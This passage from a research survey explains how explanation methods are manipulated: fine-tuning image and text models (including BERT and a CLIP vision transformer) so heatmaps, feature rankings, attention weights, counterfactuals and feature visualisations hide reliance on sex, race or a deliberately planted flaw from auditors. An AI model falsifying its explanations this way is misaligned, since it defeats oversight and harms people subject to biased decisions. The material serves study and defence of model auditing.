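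Some explanation methods don't require a second derivative. LRP is computed from activations and weights, and activations change with the weights even in a ReLU network. Grad-CAM normally uses a gradient, but after its last convolutional block, ResNet50 only averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum. The gradient is therefore equal to the weights of that sum, up to a constant factor, and the heatmap is as easy to differentiate as any other layer.

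### Four fooling losses

Heo and colleagues write the whole objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{D}; w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{fool}}; w, w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ are the original weights and $w$ are the new ones. $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the fooling loss. The manipulator may compute the two losses on different data sets, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{fool}}$. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the manipulator will give up for a better false map, and ranged from 0.25 to 15 in the experiments.

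Location fooling pulls every map towards a fixed mask $m$, which is 1 where the map should be bright and 0 elsewhere. If $h_i(w)$ is the map of image $i$ for its correct class and $d$ is the number of cells in the map, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_i(w) - m\big\|^2$$

In the image experiments, the mask is a frame whose thickness is one seventh of the image's width, so it covers about half of the area. The user sees a heatmap that highlights the edges of the picture, whatever the picture shows. For the income model, Heo and colleagues used the same loss and set the mask to zero for race and sex.

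Top-k fooling suppresses the parts of the image that mattered most in the original map. If $P_i$ is the set of pixels that had the top $k$ per cent of scores for image $i$ under the original weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in P_i} \big|h_{i,j}(w)\big|$$

This loss has no target for the rest of the image, so the manipulator does not control what the map will highlight instead.

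Centre-mass fooling moves the heatmap's centre of gravity. For a one-dimensional map the centre is

$$C(h) = \frac{\sum_j j\,h_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

and the loss is the distance between the new centre and the old one with a minus sign, so that training makes the distance as large as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|C(h_i(w)) - C(h_i(w_0))\big\|_1$$

Heo and colleagues group these three losses under the name passive fooling, because they aim only at an uninformative map. Active fooling aims at a map that points to the wrong object. It takes two classes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and swaps their explanations:

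$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\Big(\big\|h_{i,c_1}(w) - h_{i,c_2}(w_0)\big\|^2 + \big\|h_{i,c_2}(w) - h_{i,c_1}(w_0)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The two classes were African elephant and fire engine. Heo and colleagues assembled 1,300 collages, 1,100 for training and 200 for testing. Each was a two-by-two grid of two elephant photographs and two fire-engine photographs, in varied positions so that the network could not learn to highlight fixed locations. They still computed the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and they consider this separation essential for maintaining accuracy. If the swap works, a user who asks why the network answered "elephant" gets a heatmap that highlights the fire engine.

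### Holding the model to the labels or to its old outputs

The classification loss in this objective refers only to the correct labels. Anders and colleagues instead hold the manipulated model $\tilde g$ to the outputs of the original model $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big\|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\big\|^2 + \gamma\sum_i\big\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\big\|^2$$

where $h^t$ is the target explanation. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which manipulates a different kind of explanation within Heo and colleagues' framework, also compares the new model's outputs with the old ones, using a cross-entropy between the two.

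A loss based on labels preserves only accuracy. If one network is right on 72.4% of images and its manipulated copy on 71.5%, they disagree on at least 0.9% of the images and could disagree on as many as 56%. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.9% if the two networks start from the same weights and move only slightly apart, but Heo and colleagues don't report it. The loss of Anders and colleagues penalises every change in the output, including a change from one wrong answer to another. It also requires no labels, so a manipulator could use it with any suitable inputs.

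The choice of loss also affects whether fine-tuning preserves a bias. Suppose the original model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A loss based on labels lets fine-tuning remove this bias wherever the labels do not support it. A loss based on the original outputs penalises any change to the unfair rejections, so it suits a developer who wants to keep the decisions and change only the explanation. Even then, the new model could reach the same decisions by using a proxy for sex.

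Fine-tuning with cross-entropy could change a logit's attribution map without changing the loss, by adding the same function to every logit. But Anders and colleagues define $g$ as the output before the softmax, so their loss penalises such an addition on the training data. The manipulation therefore has to rely mainly on the slope of $g$ in directions that lead away from the data.

Penalising an attribution can also change what a model relies on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They find the direction that represents an unwanted concept inside the network and add the squared attribution of that direction to the training loss. One test used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which the type of bird always matched the background during training, so a classifier could succeed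 in training by using only the background. With the penalty, accuracy reached its ceiling even on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, which a classifier that used only the background could not achieve. Location fooling of race and sex uses a similar penalty on input features, so it may have unintentionally made the income model rely less on race and sex.

### How often the false maps appear

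Heo and colleagues applied the four losses to VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked Grad-CAM and a version of LRP that stops at a late layer, so their main results concern coarse heatmaps. They found this version of LRP easier to manipulate than LRP carried all the way to the pixels. They did not target gradients at that layer because the maps were too noisy.

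To count successes, they defined a fooling success rate. Each image $i$ gets a test score $t_i$, and the rate is the share of images whose score falls in a chosen interval $R$:

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{t_i \in R\}$$

Location fooling counts as successful on an image if the fooling loss for that image is at most 0.2, and top-k fooling if the loss is at most 0.3. Centre-mass fooling counts as successful if the map's centre of mass moves by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. Active fooling is measured with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. The new elephant map counts as fooled if its correlation with the old fire-engine map exceeds its correlation with the old elephant map by at least 0.5.

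They chose these thresholds by looking at heatmaps from different stages of training and judging when the fooling had worked. The threshold for location fooling looks lenient. If the values in a map lie between 0 and 1, like those of the mask, a uniform grey map scores about 0.25. A map with 0.56 throughout the frame and 0.44 throughout the centre scores 0.19 and counts as a success, though few viewers would notice the frame. The published examples look much more convincing than this, but the success rate alone doesn't show how many images look that convincing. Noppel and colleagues report the distance between the actual and target maps instead of a success rate, because a success rate needs a threshold.

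The table gives the success rate for each attack, with the network's top-1 accuracy after the attack (the share of images for which its first choice is correct) in brackets. The passive rates come from 10,000 randomly chosen validation images, and the accuracies come from all 50,000. The active rates come from the 200 test collages and are listed with elephant first and fire engine second.

| Attack and method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
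|---|---|---|---|
| None | (72.4) | (76.1) | (74.4) |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 (71.5) | 97.3 (74.2) | 81.8 (73.7) |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 (71.8) | 83.2 (73.0) | 26.6 (72.5) |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 (72.1) | 99.9 (74.7) | 98.3 (73.1) |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 (71.6) | 61.5 (73.7) | 53.8 (72.3) |
| Centre-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 (70.6) | 67.3 (74.7) | 72.7 (72.4) |
| Centre-mass, LRP | 99.9 (70.4) | 63.3 (73.4) | 51.9 (72.8) |
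| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 (71.2) | 76.0 / 87.5 (75.9) | 4.0 / 0.0 (71.7) |
| Active, LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 (71.3) | 34.0 / 31.5 (74.7) | 0.0 / 0.0 (71.9) |

All but one of the passive attacks succeeded on more than half of the images, none of which were used in the fine-tuning. Location fooling of Grad-CAM on VGG19 reduced accuracy by 0.9 points, or 450 extra errors in 50,000 images. Heo and colleagues put the typical loss at about 2 points, with a range of 0.2 to 3.1. An auditor who sees only the manipulated network would have no reason to find its 71.5% accuracy suspicious, but a client who knows that the public VGG19 scores 72.4% might question the difference. Heo and colleagues compare only with the downloaded networks, not with copies fine-tuned without a fooling loss, so some of the drop may come from the extra training itself.

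Active fooling was much less reliable. It swapped both of VGG19's LRP maps on about 95% of the collages, but when Heo and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM on the same network, the fire-engine map moved to the elephant in 70% of cases and the elephant map moved to the fire engine in only 1%. VGG19 can produce swapped Grad-CAM maps, because the attack on LRP also swapped them, in 96.5% of cases. On DenseNet121, active fooling almost never met the threshold and still lowered accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points. Heo and colleagues point out that the threshold is conservative and that some of the DenseNet121 heatmaps spread from one object to both.

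They also concluded that active fooling did not reduce accuracy on the two classes it targets, but VGG19 may be an exception. After the attack on LRP, its accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78% (from 47 to 39 of the 50 validation images), while its top-5 accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.6 points. None of the other attacks changed the accuracy on either class by more than four images. With so few images, the large drop may be partly chance, but it occurred in the network where the swap worked best.

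### Drawing a 42 in the heatmap

Anders and colleagues set a harder test by requiring every heatmap to show the number 42. A frame around the picture is a simpler target, and top-k and centre-mass fooling don't specify the final shape of the map. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For the first two they trained a small network with two convolutional layers, and for CIFAR-10 they used VGG16. They then fine-tuned each network on their loss with $\gamma = 4$ until it converged.

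They measured the match between the maps and the target with the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It slides a small window over two images $a$ and $b$ and compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the pixel values inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

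The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1. A blank map can have a low mean squared error against a sparse target, but it scores close to zero in any window where the target has structure, because its covariance with the target there is zero. It can still score well in windows where the target is empty.

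The SSIM between the manipulated maps and the 42 was about 0.8, and the 42 is easy to read in the published examples. The match held on test images as well as on the training set. It also held for integrated gradients and LRP, although Theorem 2 doesn't cover integrated gradients.

According to the paper's text, accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points. That fits the two simpler data sets, where no attack cost more than 0.24 points, but CIFAR-10 lost more:

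| Explanation attacked | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Input gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient times input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

The drop on CIFAR-10 was between 0.4 and 0.9 points. The probabilities also changed most on CIFAR-10, where the mean squared difference between the original and the manipulated model's probabilities was between 0.006 and 0.009, compared with at most 0.0013 on MNIST and 0.0002 on FashionMNIST.

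The 42 shows that a manipulator can dictate the whole shape of the map. A real manipulator would not draw a 42, because anyone who saw it would know that something was wrong. They could instead choose a plausible target, such as a heatmap centred on the object or an explanation that attributes a loan decision mostly to income.

### What makes the attack harder

How easily a network can be fooled depends on its type, but three networks are too few to show why. Heo and colleagues suggest a link to the network's complexity, but don't settle on a way to measure it. DenseNet121, which resisted active fooling, has the fewest weights of the three, about 8 million compared with about 144 million in VGG19. A small network may have less spare capacity to learn a false map alongside its real task. Still, DenseNet121 isn't immune to all fooling, since top-k fooling of its Grad-CAM maps succeeded on 98.3%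 of images.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify deliberately altered images correctly, did not prevent the attack either. This training tends to make the network's gradients smoother. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet50, then continued that training with location fooling added. The Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame, while accuracy stayed about the same on clean and attacked images.

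On ResNet50 and DenseNet121, every passive attack succeeded more often against Grad-CAM than against LRP. On VGG19, the two were about equally easy to fool, except that centre-mass fooling succeeded more often against LRP. Grad-CAM was probably easier to fool on ResNet50 partly because its map there has only 7 by 7 cells and depends on the last layers in a simple way. The fooling loss has to control only 49 values, compared with 150,528 in an input-gradient map.

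SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, seems to be harder to fool:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla g(x + \epsilon_i)$$

Dombrowski and colleagues say that 10 to 50 copies are typical. They also prove that, for a one-layer ReLU network and a suitable kind of noise, the average over infinitely many copies equals the gradient of the same network with softplus in place of ReLU. Averaging smooths out the corners that make gradient maps change abruptly.

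The averaging rules out the cheapest manipulations, such as adding a tiny, steep ripple to the output, because the ripple's ups and downs cancel over a wider neighbourhood. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that the manipulator wants to change the averaged slope in some direction by $s$. The scores of the two models must then differ, on at least some inputs, by

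$$\max|\tilde g - g| \;\geq\; 1.25\,\sigma s$$

With noise of 0.01, a ripple of height 0.001 can change the averaged slope by at most 0.08, however steep the ripple is at a single point.

The larger difference in scores can occur on noisy inputs that nobody checks, so SmoothGrad's averaging doesn't protect against a manipulation that is the same over a wide region. For example, the bank that hides its weight on gender uses a linear model, whose gradient is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad returns exactly the manipulated weights.

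In the experiment by Heo and colleagues, fooling SmoothGrad substantially reduced the network's accuracy. They applied location fooling to VGG19's input gradients and checked the SmoothGrad maps during fine-tuning. By the time these maps looked convincingly false, the network had lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's first five choices. The passive attacks on Grad-CAM and LRP had lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

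That figure comes from one network and one mask, and depends on a visual judgement of when the maps were false enough. The fooling loss used the plain gradient rather than the SmoothGrad map. A manipulator who put SmoothGrad into the loss might do better, but would have to compute 10 to 50 gradient maps per image in every training step. Heo and colleagues do not report how much accuracy is lost when only the plain input gradient is fooled, so part of the 10 points may come from the difficulty of controlling such a detailed map rather than from the averaging.

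Other experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports training networks on a version of MNIST so that their input gradients matched a meaningless patch in the top left corner. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training, yet the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable too. Making a SmoothGrad map uninterpretable is easier than making it show a chosen image, but it may be enough for a manipulator who only wants to hide a feature. Integrated gradients, like SmoothGrad, average over many points, and Anders and colleagues still manipulated them on CIFAR-10 while losing less than one point of accuracy.

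### Evidence from newer models

The networks in these experiments are all convolutional and date from 2014 to 2017. Few published replications use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and are now widely used in image recognition. Most recent studies of false heatmaps on such models change the images, not the weights. Babadi and Karimipour, who shifted the heatmaps of CLIP in 2026, cite Heo and colleagues as their example of retraining a model to mislead Grad-CAM and LRP. They describe existing attacks on explanations as largely confined to models that handle only images. Pesce and colleagues tested a vision transformer, among other models, but also changed only the inputs.

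The closest result on a transformer's weights concerns feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures meant to show what a feature detects. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) changed a large CLIP vision transformer so that a feature that responds to assault rifles produced a misleading visualisation. The paper gives no success rate for attribution maps.

The method does not require a convolutional network. Vision transformers usually use GELU, a smooth activation function that Noppel and colleagues list as a possible substitute for ReLU, so the second derivatives are available without replacing it. Fel and colleagues also trained DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision transformers, with attribution penalties in the loss while preserving their task performance. Each penalty acts on one internal direction at a time, which is a much easier target than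 a whole heatmap. No one has measured how much accuracy a manipulator would have to give up to dictate such a model's full attribution map.

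## Manipulating feature rankings, attention weights, counterfactuals and feature visualisations

Heatmaps suit photographs, but an auditor who checks a loan model is more likely to ask where sex or race ranks among the features, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan. A manipulator can falsify many of these answers with the kind of extra loss term that Heo and colleagues used for heatmaps.

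### Pushing one feature down the ranking

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, retrained neural networks so that a single sensitive feature would look unimportant. This takes less control than shaping a heatmap, because only one slope per record has to shrink. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

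where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $x_{ij}$ is the value of the sensitive feature $j$ in record $i$, and $\alpha$ is 3. Heo and colleagues had worked with the logit of the correct class. The slope of the loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit cannot reduce this penalty.

Dimanov and colleagues used four public data sets: Adult, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending. Across these, they hid ten features one at a time, including age, race, sex and marital status. The table shows the results of hiding sex in the Adult training data, for networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least. The counts are averages over ten networks.

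| Explanation method | Average rank before | After | Records with sex near the top (top five) before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0.0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |

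The loss contains only a gradient, yet sex fell in all six rankings. The SHAP scores came from a gradient-based approximation, so LIME is the only black-box method of the six. LIME also still ranked sex in the top five for more records than any other method did.

On test data, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on three of the data sets and by 4 to 6 on German Credit. The share of predictions that changed was larger, at about 7% on the bank data, 10% on Adult and 16 to 19% on the other two. For the sex feature on Adult, 10.3% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. With two classes, every changed prediction either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of people lost a correct prediction and 3.8% gained one.

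Dimanov and colleagues also computed six fairness measures before and after the attack, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity compares how often qualified people in each group get the favourable decision. The attack moved the sensitive feature to the bottom of the ranking in every model, but some models became fairer and others less fair.

It is less clear whether the retrained models still used the feature. Dimanov and colleagues think they did, because these models were more accurate than models trained with the feature held constant. Sex takes only two values in the data, say 0 and 1, and a function can be flat at both and still rise between them. For example, $3x^2 - 2x^3$ rises from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero at each end. Integrated gradients, however, add up the slopes between the two values and would count the whole rise. The low integrated gradients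 scores for sex therefore suggest that no large hidden jump remained in the Adult models, though this evidence is indirect because the other features change along the same path.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) replicated the attack on an Adult model in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, with similar results. The retrained model's output no longer depended on sex at all, yet its predictions matched the original model's for more than 98% of the test records. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model relied more on marital status and recorded family relationship.

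The explanation of this model was true, but an auditor who took it as evidence of fairness would be wrong. Changing an applicant's recorded sex would not reveal the problem either, because the model ignores that entry. The auditor would have to compare outcomes between men and women. Begley and colleagues propose using Shapley values to divide the gap in outcomes among the features. A manipulator can still shift attribution from sex to marital status, but the scores must add up to the whole gap.

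### Attention weights that skip the words that matter

Many text models contain attention layers, which combine the vectors that represent the words into a weighted average. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and people often read them as a measure of how much each word mattered. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set $I$ of words to hide and trained models on

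$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the hidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The model computes attention weights while making a prediction, so the penalty needs no second derivatives. BERT, a widely used language model, has twelve sets of attention weights, or heads, in every layer. Since an auditor might inspect each head separately, Pruthi and colleagues also tried a version that penalises whichever head gives the hidden words the most attention.

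In the main test, a model reads a short biography and predicts whether its subject is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made words such as "she" and "Mr" useful clues. They then hid those words. In a second task, the model identified the subject's gender, which the data set's makers had defined by the pronouns. In a third, it judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the researchers hid the entire review.

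The table gives accuracy and the share of attention on the hidden words, both as percentages, for $\lambda = 0.1$. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and passes information from word to word. The BERT figures are for the head with the most attention on the hidden words.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Original accuracy | Original attention | Manipulated accuracy | Manipulated attention |
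|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |

The first column makes this experiment convincing. A model without access to the pronouns gets only 63.3% of the gender cases right, so the manipulated model, at 100%, must be using them. The smaller BiLSTM lost 16 points of accuracy when trained to hide its use of a whole review, but BERT did not.

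The hidden words still influenced the models' predictions in two ways. In a BiLSTM, each word's vector picks up information from neighbouring words before the attention layer averages the vectors. Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, and the model still classified over 99% of the gender cases correctly. A simpler model, in which words do not exchange information before the averaging, fell to about 50% under the same test. Its vectors for the hidden words had instead become longer during training, and a weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times longer than usual contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one.

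Three graduate students looked at biographies with the attention weights highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the original model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. The sample was very small, although the students agreed almost perfectly.

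### A second network that supplies the gradients

Other users of text models prefer gradients, which take all of the weights into account. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, first tried to train false gradients directly into language models, much as Heo and colleagues had done with image networks, but accuracy dropped noticeably in preliminary tests. They then left the original model $f$ alone and trained a small second network $g$, the façade, whose output they added to it:

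$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

The façade minimises

$$-\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is word $j$'s share of the total gradient-times-input score, $A$ is the set of words that the manipulator wants to highlight, and $\lambda_g$ is 1,000. $H$ is the entropy of the façade's predictions, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The façade therefore learns to have very large gradients at the chosen words while favouring no class, so it hardly affects the decision.

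These two aims are easier to combine for text than for images. Each position in a text can hold only a word vector from a fixed list. The façade's output can be nearly the same at all of these vectors and still have a steep gradient at each one, because no real text falls between them.

An auditor could spot a separate network attached to the first, so Wang and colleagues merged the two layer by layer. They placed each pair of weight matrices in opposite corners of a larger matrix and filled the rest with zeros. The merged model runs on the standard code for a larger version of BERT. Shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros would make the merger harder to detect, but Wang and colleagues tried this only briefly.

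One façade highlighted the first word of every text. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.7% before the merger and 92.8% after it, and 99% of the predictions stayed the same. The share of reviews in which the first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, it rose from 7.9% to 98.3%. SmoothGrad's apparent resistance in Heo and colleagues' image experiment therefore does not carry over to text. The attack worked less well on question answering, where the first word had the highest score in 49% of cases.

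Integrated gradients changed only from 2.2% to 2.8% on the reviews. A likely reason is that they must add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the text. The façade's output changes little, so its contribution stays small however large its gradient is at the text itself. Wang and colleagues instead credit implementation invariance, the rule that two models with identical outputs must get identical scores, but this seems less likely because plain gradients obey the same rule. They had more success when they first fine-tuned the original model to have small gradients. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word top in 47.8% of reviews, but in only 5.6% of cases on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

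They also tested the attack on a biased model trained on the same surgeon and physician biographies that Pruthi and colleagues used. A façade trained on film reviews to highlight very common words, such as "the", worked on this model without further training. The average gradient score of gender pronouns was 15% above the average for all words before the merger and 56% below it afterwards. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Integrated gradients still highlighted the pronouns, scoring them 43% above average before the merger and 54% above average afterwards.

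### Counterfactuals that become cheap for one group

A counterfactual explanation usually comes from a search. A standard method, named after Wachter, starts at the applicant's record $x$ and moves downhill on

$$G(x, x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x') - 1\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the probability of a favourable decision and $d$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$. The search stops in the first valley it reaches, which may not be the nearest one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models whose valleys lie far from real records but close to slightly altered ones.

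The model's owner trains the model together with a small perturbation $\delta$. An auditor who runs the counterfactual search on the real records finds that men and women need equally large changes to get a loan. When a man applies, the owner secretly adds $\delta$ to his record before running the search, which then returns a much smaller change. In one illustration, $\delta$ alters the man's age by half a year.

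Training has two stages. The first finds a small $\delta$ that almost turns a rejection into an acceptance for members of the favoured group, while keeping the model accurate. The second holds $\delta$ fixed and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x+\delta))\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prot}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big]\Big)^2$$

where $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search returns, and the averages run over rejected members of the favoured and the protected group. The second term makes changes cheap for the favoured group once the owner adds $\delta$. The third makes the two groups look alike to the auditor.

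To minimise this, the manipulator has to know how the search's result $x^*$ moves when the weights $\theta$ change, even though the search may take hundreds of steps. A shortcut avoids tracing those steps. The slope of $G$ is zero wherever the search ends, and it must still be zero at the new end point after a small change in the weights. This gives

$$\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x'^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial \theta\,\partial x'}$$

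The formula needs only the end point, so it works with any search that minimises $G$.

Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 99 features describing US communities. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime, and the protected group is communities where most residents are Black. An unmodified network was right 81.2% of the time.

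| Search method | Cost, protected | Cost, others | Cost, others with $\delta$ | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1× | 80.9 |
| Wachter, sparse version | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3× | 77.9 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6× | 79.2 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5× | 81.1 |

The twentyfold reduction is the exception. On German Credit, where the search could change only seven features, the reduction for Wachter's method was less than twofold. According to the paper's introduction, there is no loss of accuracy, but the models for the sparse version and for prototypes lost 3.3 and 2.0 points. With DiCE, an auditor would also have seen a gap of 7 between the groups.

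A counterfactual explanation should give roughly the smallest change that would alter the decision. Under the Wachter attack, a change of size 1.8 was available, but the search reported changes of about 35. The explanations were therefore wrong for everyone, including the favoured group. The loss does not stop $\delta$ from helping the protected group as well, and the published results do not show whether it does. The unfairness may lie entirely in the owner's choice of whose records to alter, which an auditor who tests only the model would not see.

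Starting the search from a noisy copy of the record weakened the attack most. When Slack and colleagues trained a new model against this defence, it achieved a reduction of at most 1.2×, and its accuracy fell to 75.3%. Random starting points still allowed a reduction of 4.3×. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller network also weakened the attack, but a network with a quarter of the weights was only 72% accurate.

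### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisations explain part of a network instead of a prediction. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. None of the images produced along the way resembles a photograph, so a manipulator can change how the unit responds to them without affecting how it responds to photographs.

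Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding parts to the network, with no fooling loss. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A small extra classifier $E$ outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during visualisation. With a large constant $k$, the new unit

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

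equals $F$ on photographs and $D$ during visualisation. It detects feathers, but its picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, the wrong picture in this way. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ occasionally mistakes one kind of image for the other.

Their second method needs no classifier and instead adds units with such a strong negative bias that no photograph switches them on. Visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they switch on the extra units, which then determine the picture. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

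Anyone who inspects the architecture can find such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed only the weights. Let $q$ be the image in the coordinates that the visualisation software adjusts, and $q^t$ the picture the manipulator wants. Bareeva and colleagues sampled points $q$ from a "tunnel" that leads from the usual starting noise to $q^t$, and trained the unit $f$ so that its gradient there points at the target:

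$$\mathcal{L}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\big\|\nabla f(q) - \gamma\,(q^t - q)\big\|^2$$

A step of size $\epsilon$ along this gradient covers a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, fifty steps leave 0.5% of the original distance. A second loss term penalises any change in how the unit and the rest of its layer respond to real images, which is a stricter condition than preserving accuracy.

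In one test, they changed the feature visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output to resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. At a moderate setting, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The new visualisation contained the dog's eyes, its spotted coat and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. Among classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, producing a convincing fake lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks and by 2 to 5 in the widest.

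In their main case, Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector on top of a CLIP vision transformer, deliberately labelling every assault rifle as harmless. An auditor could expose this flaw by finding that a feature whose picture shows a rifle pushes the detector towards "no weapon". To hide the flaw, the researchers manipulated the feature's picture to resemble a gentoo penguin. Afterwards, the detector still passed every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.3% to 98.0%.

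The auditor can also look at the real images that activate the feature most. The top 100 for the rifle feature included no penguins and changed little after the attack. The overlap between the lists from before and after the attack (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit.

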